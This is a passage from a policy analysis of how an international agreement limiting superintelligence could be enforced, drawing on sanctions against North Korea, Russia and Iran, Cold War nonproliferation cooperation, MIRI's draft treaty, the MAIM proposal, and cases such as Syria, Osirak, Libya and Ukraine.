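Once a programme exists, sanctions are useful mainly because they can be lifted in exchange for limits. In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on uranium enrichment for relief from sanctions, including UN measures that Russia and China had voted for. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored the American sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's work saw this as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other political party.

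A target that expects this will demand more in advance or refuse to deal. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, for instance with government export credits, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals in future because the sources of its past success are declining. An AI agreement backed by both the United States and China might be more believable than an American promise alone, if China's part of the relief did not depend on American elections.

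### North Korea since 2006

The UN Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that tracks violations, lists them all. The table gives the main steps.

| Year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and on sales of luxury goods |
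| 2009 | Ban on nearly all arms exports, cargo inspections, a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
| 2013 | Restrictions on banking and cash transfers that could fund weapons |
| 2016 | Limits on exports of coal, iron and other minerals |
| August and September 2017 | Bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limits on oil imports |
| December 2017 | Refined oil imports cut to 500,000 barrels a year, ban on importing industrial machinery and vehicles, workers abroad to return by December 2019 |

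The early resolutions hardly touched ordinary trade, but those of 2016 and 2017 restricted it. KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, put North Korea's exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and $240 million in 2018. The country closed its borders against Covid-19 in January 2020, so sanctions explain only part of the very low figures that followed. Official figures also miss smuggling, such as coal transferred between ships at sea.

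The losses mattered to Kim Jong Un, who offered to dismantle nuclear facilities at Yongbyon when he met Trump in Hanoi in February 2019. According to his foreign minister, he asked in return for relief from the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. Trump thought this was too much to give in exchange. The sanctions had led Kim to offer to give up some production of nuclear material, but not the weapons he already had.

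North Korea has continued building nuclear weapons. It tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, estimated its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, and in June North Korea unveiled another site that South Korea believes is a uranium enrichment plant. These details come from Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council.

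The government has found other ways to earn money. Its hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, and, as noted earlier, about $2 billion in 2025. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned the state another $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

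Theft and foreign labour together brought North Korea roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025, about as much as its annual exports fell between 2016 and 2018. The comparison is rough, because coal costs money to mine and thieves lose part of what they steal when they launder it. The total also excludes arms sales to Russia, and nobody outside the two governments knows what Russia has paid for them.

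Under sanctions, North Korea has found money easier to replace than machinery. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency, says that UN limits on importing industrial machinery and parts are still a major obstacle to growth, even though the economy has grown modestly in recent years (ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit with Chinese President* (2026)). AI chips would probably also be harder to get than the money to buy them. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, so the obstacle to owning a very large cluster is the difficulty of finding a seller who could deliver that many.

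North Korean officials deny that sanctions matter. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said no new sanctions would block the country's development (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). A month later the ministry responded to a joint statement by 11 countries and the European Union supporting enforcement, calling it a "strategic failure" (Yonhap, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). Officials would say this whether or not the sanctions hurt, so Kim's request for sanctions relief in Hanoi is better evidence of their effect.

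MIRI cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that defies a ban. But the Security Council tightened those sanctions over 11 years, during which North Korea went from its first nuclear test to missiles that could probably reach the United States. If a single superintelligence could be fatal, sanctions that take that long to reach full strength would come too late.

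### Russia since 2022

Sanctions against Russia failed first as a threat and later as a penalty. American and European leaders warned for months that invading Ukraine would bring massive economic sanctions, and Russia depended heavily on European customers for its gas. Vladimir Putin invaded anyway in February 2022.

Putin may have expected milder penalties, like those that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014. A month into the war, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov complained that nobody trying to predict the sanctions could have imagined a freeze on Russia's central bank reserves, of which Western governments had immobilised about $300 billion. If Lavrov was being honest, the heaviest penalty had no deterrent effect, because Moscow did not see it coming. A coalition enforcing an AI limit could avoid that mistake by publishing its penalties in detail. But a clearer warning would not have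 helped if Putin expected a quick victory, or wanted control of Ukraine enough to accept almost any economic loss.

The sanctions have not made Russia withdraw from Ukraine in nearly five years of war. The Russian economy shrank slightly in 2022, then grew by around 4% in both 2023 and 2024, helped by heavy military spending, before growth slowed sharply in 2025. Russia sells its oil mainly to China and India, and it has replaced many Western suppliers with Chinese ones.

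Sanctions have reduced Russia's technology imports less than Western governments hoped, and have changed its conduct even less. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of the goods most useful for making weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the restrictions. Many were Western products that reached Russia through China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

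Those figures measure what Russia paid, so the quantity of goods it received may have fallen further. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for export-controlled goods from China rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. At those prices, the same budget buys about half as much. Sanctions have therefore worked somewhat like a heavy tax on Russia's purchases. A government fighting a war will pay that tax for drone parts, but it might be less willing to pay it for 100,000 AI chips whose benefits are uncertain.

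Western governments are still trying to close gaps in their sanctions. In November 2026 the European Union created an office to coordinate its sanctions on Russia and North Korea and counter evasion (Sokolin, 2026, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*). Dealing with the two countries together makes sense because each now helps the other evade sanctions.

### Russia's veto and the panel of experts

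Russia voted for all ten UN resolutions against North Korea, but it had far less reason to enforce them once it was under sanctions itself and needed ammunition. By May 2025 North Korea had sent Russia more than 11,000 soldiers, about 9 million shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*, which summarises the findings of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

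A UN panel of experts had been investigating these arms deliveries. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which ran out a month later. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the extension, and China abstained. Russian diplomats argued that the sanctions were outdated and that the Council should review them every year.

The sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel closed because its mandate needed regular renewal. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving its inspectors a mandate that lasts until the members vote to end it.

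Three months after the veto, Putin and Kim signed a partnership treaty in Pyongyang. In it, the two governments promise military help if either is attacked, reject unilateral sanctions, and agree to cooperate in science, including AI. There is no public evidence that Russia has given North Korea advanced chips, and Russia has few to spare. It could more easily send engineers, share software or provide remote access to Russian computers.

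The United States and ten of its allies and partners, including South Korea and Japan, founded the MSMT in October 2024 to do the panel's work outside the UN. They can share intelligence and publish without Russian or Chinese approval, but Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to regard the group as less authoritative than a body with a UN mandate. The old panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder for governments to dismiss as American propaganda.

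In September 2026 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, nearly seven years after the deadline for sending them home. Most of them, 20,000 to 70,000, were in China, and another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia. Russian officials disguised some of the workers as students, and some workers built military drones at factories in Alabuga, Tatarstan. The North Korean government takes 80% to 90% of the workers' wages.

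Even with good intelligence services, 11 governments cannot estimate within a factor of two how many workers North Korea has sent abroad, so they may also struggle to count a few thousand smuggled chips. The MSMT warned 35 governments before it published, and offered to report any steps they took to investigate or send workers home. An AI coalition could do the same with countries whose companies resell chips, since some governments would rather act quietly than appear on a public list of offenders.

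### China's leverage over Pyongyang

China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official foreign trade in 2025, according to ABC News, so no other government could do as much damage to the North Korean economy by closing a border. The collapse in North Korea's exports after 2016 is good evidence of this. China was already the main customer for the coal, seafood and textiles that the UN banned, and the bans would have achieved little if China had not enforced them. In early 2003, China reportedly stopped sending oil through a pipeline to North Korea for three days. North Korea agreed to talks in Beijing soon afterwards, but it did not give up its nuclear programme.

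China seems unwilling to use that power now. On 1 December 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Kim on a state visit to Beijing and called for more trade and cross-border infrastructure. The Chinese account of their talks did not mention denuclearisation (Bahk, 2026, *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen*). Teo and Ng (2026), in *China seeks influence over North Korea while sidestepping nuclear issue*, caution that Beijing has not necessarily abandoned hope of it. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the real test will be whether China delivers economic cooperation that UN resolutions restrict.

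Beijing is reluctant to cut off all trade with North Korea because the country's collapse could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to it. Kim knows this, so such a threat is hard for him to believe, although a cutoff would hurt him more than anything Washington could do. Kim also benefits from having Russia as a second patron. For example, North Korea once depended on a Chinese company for its internet connection, but a Russian company opened another link in 2017, so Beijing can no longer disconnect the country alone.

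This may be changing in China's favour. Lim thinks Kim wants China as a "safety net" because he cannot be sure how Russia will treat him after the war in Ukraine. But analysts quoted in CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) doubt that closer ties will necessarily give Beijing more leverage. China would find it awkward to threaten North Korea just after promising it friendship.

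Narrow measures by China would be more believable than a full embargo. China could search cargo for AI chips, prosecute the companies that resell them and expel North Korean IT workers who break the rules. None of these measures would risk bringing down Kim's government, and they would make it considerably harder for North Korea to obtain a large cluster.

### How the superpowers enforced the NPT

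The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to uphold the nuclear nonproliferation regime during the Cold War, despite being enemies. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine two older explanations of how this worked. In one, the NPT was a grand bargain that most countries accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear states. In the other, it was a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime needed both voluntary compliance and coercion, since most states complied voluntarily and this left few enough holdouts for coercion to be manageable.

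The United States and the Soviet Union also had to collude, each helping to restrain states that sought nuclear weapons, including its own allies. If only Washington had punished an ally for seeking the bomb, Moscow could have won that ally over by being more tolerant. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change in the superpowers' attitudes to the trouble that France caused the United States and China caused the Soviet Union as they acquired nuclear weapons. They draw on records of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

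In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed this, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use the site. South Africa called off the test, but the superpowers' cooperation did not stop it from secretly building six bombs.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that difficult allies were the main reason the superpowers cooperated. In his contribution to Maddux's forum, he argues that they cooperated because the Soviet Union had become able to destroy the United States, just as the United States could destroy it, and that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. His explanation is somewhat more encouraging for AI, because the United States and China could start cooperating as soon as both felt threatened by the race, without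 first seeing an ally misuse a powerful system.

Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), gives more of the credit to the United States, attributing most states' adherence to decades of American persuasion. The method depended on embeddedness, her term for how closely a state's preferences and values matched those of the United States. A review of the book explains that ordinary diplomacy was enough for highly embedded states, while less friendly ones required senior leaders' personal involvement, inducements, or pressure from several allies at once, and openly hostile ones could face coercion.

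Her cases suggest how slow this can be. According to the Arms Control Association's review, she follows how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba joined the NPT. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, and they became full members in 1976, 1979, 1981 and 2002, respectively. An AI coalition may not have the 34 years that Cuba took to bring in its last holdouts. After Egypt joined, the United States tried and failed to get it to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

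Gibbons also warns that declining American influence threatens the regime. Russia and North Korea are about as far from the American-led order as states can be, so on her account the United States can influence them mostly through coercion. China has easier ways to influence both, and Xi could raise the subject with Putin as a partner. A coalition that included China could therefore use diplomacy in cases where the United States alone could only make threats.

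### Would Washington and Beijing enforce an AI limit together?

Russia could veto any Security Council sanctions on itself or North Korea, so the United States and China would have to act under their own laws or through the AI agreement. In the previous section's example, a trade ban began to work once members accounted for more than a third of a government's trade. The two powers account for nearly all of North Korea's official trade but only about a third of Russia's, almost all of it with China. They would probably need the European Union, India and Turkey to join them to threaten Russia with a serious loss.

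China is more likely to help enforce sanctions if it sees a Russian or North Korean AI project as a danger to itself. Nuclear weapons have made North Korea harder for Beijing to control, and Chinese officials already worry about AI escaping human control, so they would have good reasons to stop Pyongyang from building a powerful system. China has less reason to stop Russia, which it values as a partner against the United States, and a Russian laboratory several years behind the Chinese ones would not look like an urgent threat.

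Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the forum, asked whether China would be as willing as the Soviet Union was to collude with the United States. Current relations between China and the United States are not encouraging. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes an approaching three-way nuclear arms race and argues that growing competition is eroding the cooperation that nonproliferation relied on. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they negotiated the NPT, only a few years after the Cuban missile crisis.

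Enforcement would be harder for China than for the United States, because Beijing would have to confront a nuclear-armed neighbour and its most important partner, while Washington would have to restrain its allies and its own companies. Neither government has said what it would want in return for enforcing an AI limit, but their current disputes suggest what they might ask for.

China would probably want American chip controls lifted or eased. That might be a smaller concession than it seems, because Washington would have less reason to keep chips out of large Chinese data centres if inspectors were monitoring all of them. Beijing might also ask for a promise that nobody would use the agreement to overthrow the North Korean government, and for equally strict treatment of American allies with their own AI projects.

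The United States would want evidence that China was enforcing the rules on its own exporters. That could include customs data on chips, prosecutions of companies that sell to Russia, and a way to trace Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's. China would lose little by refusing to sell Russia AI chips, since its own developers want more than Chinese factories can make. It would find it much harder to cut back the wider trade that supports Russia's army, and might reject both demands if the United States made them together.

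Even states willing to join a sanctions coalition might spare their friends. Macdonald suspects that the United States would have pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan harder over their nuclear programmes if they had been less useful to it. China could make a similar exception for Russia without announcing it, by voting for every sanction and then understaffing its customs posts on the Russian border.

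## Military threats and security guarantees

A coalition that cannot stop a project with sanctions may threaten to destroy it. For the threat to work, the target has to believe that an attack is likely if it continues and much less likely if it stops, because a government that expects an attack either way gains nothing by complying. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat of this kind always includes a promise not to attack if the target complies.

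In the earlier formula, the penalty for building should therefore include only the extra risk of attack that building creates. Suppose an attack would do 20 units of harm to a government, on the scale where a successful project is worth 100.

| What the government believes | Chance of attack if it builds | Chance if it complies | Effect on the price of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise is sincere | 40% | 5% | +7 |
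| It is a target either way | 40% | 35% | +1 |
| Complying would leave it defenceless | 40% | 50% | −2 |

The threat against building is equally strong in all three cases, but in the last, the danger of attack is a reason to build.

Making the threat stronger does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Bombers near the border and a record of using them make a threat more credible, but they also make it harder for the target to believe that it won't be bombed after it complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

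### What the MIRI draft would allow

MIRI's draft agreement provides for "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Outside emergencies, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize the chips or use military force to disable them. The member must have credible evidence that the project exists or is about to start, but it can act without the other members' permission.

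Scher and colleagues require the action to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker to limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish a statement explaining what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. But because the council decides unanimously, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

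These powers would apply to states that never joined. The draft from If Anyone Builds It also applies them to states that have withdrawn, and it automatically treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Sber has probably trained a model above those limits already. If Sber trained another, a coalition member could treat it as grounds for protective action, even though Russia would see an ordinary commercial product. The coalition member would struggle to justify an airstrike as proportionate.

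Most arms-control agreements do not state military threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do so because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think clear rules also make abuse less likely. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. It argues that without inspections or a means of settling disputes, governments that feared superintelligence might attack each other's projects.

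The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the legal objection is that a training run is not an attack. Many lawyers think the right also covers an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a project that might become dangerous in a few years. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, so the members' promise to treat protective actions as lawful would not bind Russia or North Korea if they stayed out.

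Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that states would act too late if they waited for an attack. If they are right about the danger, this is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the law already permits such strikes. The Security Council can authorise force without an armed attack, but Russia could veto the authorisation.

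The precedents they cite are also weaker legally than they look. They include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. Governments do carry out such attacks, but many people consider the 2025 strikes illegal, as the British MP Ayoub Khan told Parliament the following month (Hansard, 2025). When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

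A holdout might reasonably care about this dispute even if it has little respect for international law. If the coalition can attack whenever one member finds the evidence credible, a government that complies relies on that member's honesty and the accuracy of its intelligence.

### Mutual sabotage between rivals

The best-known alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if one power tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert interference, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical strikes. Because each power knew this, none would try.

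Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks on foreign data centres. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist anyway, much as Cold War strategists described mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. They also suggest ways to keep the standoff stable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack everyone can see. A saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, with uncertain evidence about how close it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in threatening sabotage because mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. But they warn that AI may eventually make projects very hard to hack or infiltrate. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

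MAIM concerns rivals who can each build superintelligence and sabotage the others' attempts. By contrast, a coalition facing North Korea would have far more to lose from sabotage than North Korea would, and North Korea could respond with nuclear weapons rather than sabotage. MAIM also only requires states to avoid a bid for dominance, so it has no inspectors who could confirm that a state was innocent. MIRI's plan at least gives a suspected state a way to clear itself.

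### How a threat brought Syria into the chemical weapons treaty

Syria is the clearest case of a government joining a weapons treaty because it feared attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 according to the US government. President Barack Obama, who had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", prepared to bomb Syria.

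The threat was not very convincing. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama had asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over its chemical weapons within a week, though he doubted it would. Russia took up the idea the same day and pressed Syria, its ally, to accept. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention five days later.

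President Bashar al-Assad had good reason to believe the promise as well as the threat. Obama plainly did not want another war, and Russia, which had negotiated the terms, could protect Assad at the Security Council. Assad could also give up most of his chemical weapons and keep fighting, because he needed them less than his air force and his allies.

The results were impressive at first. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

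But Syria had not declared everything. By early 2015 inspectors had found traces of sarin and the nerve agent VX at a military research site where Syria had reported no such work. The government kept revising its account under questioning, and 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still unresolved when Assad fell. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which countries may own for purposes such as water treatment but may not use as a weapon.

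In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government and concluded that the sarin had probably been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. A year later, after another attack, American, British and French forces struck three sites. After that, the United States accused Syria of only one more chemical attack, with chlorine in 2019. The strikes may have helped deter further attacks, but Assad was also winning the war by then and needed chemical weapons less.

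Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW teams move around the country. The organisation reported that more than 100 sites might have been linked to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. By late 2025 its teams had visited about 20 of them and collected thousands of documents, but they still did not know how much remained.

Removing 1,300 tonnes of Syria's chemical weapons was worth a great deal even though Assad cheated. A coalition trying to prevent superintelligence would get less from a similar bargain with Russia, because a few thousand hidden chips might be enough to repeat a large training run. The threat of force against Syria also weakened once the declared chemicals were gone, because most governments did not think a small chlorine attack was worth a war. They might feel the same about a training run only slightly above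 the limit.

### What happened after Israel bombed Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq had not yet started up. For years many people treated the raid as proof that bombing could stop a nuclear programme.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer questioned this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. She argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons had been hesitant and disorganised before the attack. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one widely cited estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had progressed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

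The raid did not end Saddam's interest in the bomb, and his government learned from it to avoid large, visible sites. Defenders of the raid can reply that without it he might have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990, though there is no way to test this.

Bombing seems to have worked better in Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a reactor. American officials said that North Korea had helped Syria with it, and there is no evidence that Syria tried to build another. A state that depends on foreign suppliers can find it hard to start again, and no holdout could quickly replace thousands of advanced chips if the coalition controlled the supply. But the state would still have its technical knowledge after an attack, and copies of a trained model could survive anywhere.

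MIRI also cites Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let their successors in until November 2002. The bombing was meant to support inspections, but it left the United States and Britain knowing less about Iraq's weapons than before, and by November 2002 American officials were wrongly convinced that Iraq was hiding some.

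### Iran from the 2015 deal to the bombing

Iran's case shows that both a bargain and a military threat can fail. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also took about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges out of service. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

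Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the United States left the deal in May 2018. It then broke them one by one, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April 2025 and planned to meet again on 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

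Israel called its attack pre-emptive and said Iran was "closer than ever" to a nuclear weapon, according to a parliamentary briefing republished by Tax Research UK. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building one. On 22 June the United States bombed the sites at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. Foreign Secretary David Lammy told the British parliament that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the operation "intentionally limited", according to Hansard.

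The fighting lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant Iran was known to be running. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In September 2025 the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal came back into force, as Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026) notes. Britain, France and Germany had triggered their return. Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if the sanctions returned, according to RUSI's *Snapback*, but it stayed in.

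American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. On 28 February, before those talks had finished, Israel and the United States began a much larger war. They said they wanted to change Iran's regime as well as hit its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire began on 8 April and the two sides signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed in July.

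Other governments have now seen the United States bomb Iran twice while negotiating with it. Defenders of the attacks would say, perhaps correctly, that Iran had used earlier talks to gain time. Other governments have also seen a "limited" attack on nuclear sites followed eight months later by an attempt to topple the government. MIRI's draft forbids using protective actions for regime change, but a holdout would have to decide how far to trust that clause.

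### What nobody knows about Iran's uranium

Inspectors have still not been able to check Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally do every month. The IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, warned in April that outsiders might permanently lose track of Iran's material. It judged that the war had set back Iran's nuclear capabilities for now but might have made its leaders more determined to acquire weapons in the long run.

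Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump keeps threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Both complaints appear in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The second complaint reflects a worry that Coe and Vaynman identified in Iraq, that inspectors might collect information that helps somebody choose targets.

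Western governments see these complaints as excuses. At an IAEA meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were reversing cause and effect and blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both sides may have a point. Iran had obstructed inspectors before anyone bombed it, but it would be taking a real risk if it now showed them where its uranium was.

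Iran remains in the NPT and said in November that it had not suspended its commitments under the treaty (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). But pressure to leave is growing. A member of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill in the spring (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called a review of Iran's membership and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity". The week before, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of the national security council, had said that nobody had decided to change the nuclear doctrine (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). By 23 November withdrawal bills were on parliament's register, and a senior member said that deputies were willing to pass them, the Russian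 magazine Profil reported.

Iran has reasons to wait before leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think the threat to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving. Russia and China do not support withdrawal, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) noted that a new full-scale attack also seemed less likely after the American midterm elections.

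In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the June 2025 strike on Iran as a case where this method worked. A threat of force from several great powers might well deter a ruler who did not fear superintelligence, but Iran is poor evidence that it would. Years of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60%. The bombing destroyed plants and may have delayed a weapon by years, but the attackers no longer know where the most dangerous material is. A coalition that bombed a data centre could likewise lose track of the chips if the country had already moved them.

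### Libya's disarmament and Gaddafi's fall

Libya was once the standard example of a successful promise. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longest-range missiles. American and British experts removed the nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

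Fear probably contributed to Gaddafi's decision, since American troops had overthrown Saddam Hussein that spring. But Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that threats worked only because the United States and Britain also made it clear that they wanted to change his policies, not remove him.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months, and rebels captured and killed him in October.

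Western governments had never promised to let Gaddafi attack his own people, and the uprising had nothing to do with his weapons, but these facts would not reassure another dictator. Any ruler who might one day face a revolt would want to know whether the guarantee would still hold if that happened, and Western governments could hardly promise to stand by during a massacre.

It is much less clear that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. Much of the equipment Libya had bought from the Khan network was still in crates, so Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had carried on. Gaddafi gave up only a distant prospect of a deterrent, so Libya is weak evidence of what happens to states that surrender working weapons.

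### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine comes closer to such a test. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory and a larger number of smaller ones. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired them at the time, although its engineers might eventually have gained control.

Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and joined the NPT in December 1994. In return it received fuel for its power reactors, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

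American negotiators of the Budapest Memorandum insisted on the word "assurances" because a guarantee might have implied a duty to send troops. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Britain, which had not promised to fight, sent weapons and imposed sanctions instead. Russia broke its promise, but the memorandum included no penalty for doing so, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

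A security guarantee in an AI agreement is weak if the state most likely to attack is also a guarantor and nobody has agreed to stop it. Russia broke its own assurances to Ukraine, so it will probably put little faith in similar assurances from other states.

### What North Korea says about disarmed states

North Korean officials have argued for more than 20 years that disarming invites attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the foreign ministry said that disarming through inspections does not avert war "but rather sparks it". As NATO bombed Libya in March 2011, a spokesman said that the United States had coaxed Gaddafi into disarming with talk of security guarantees and better relations, and had then attacked him. After a nuclear test in January 2016, the state news agency KCNA said that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

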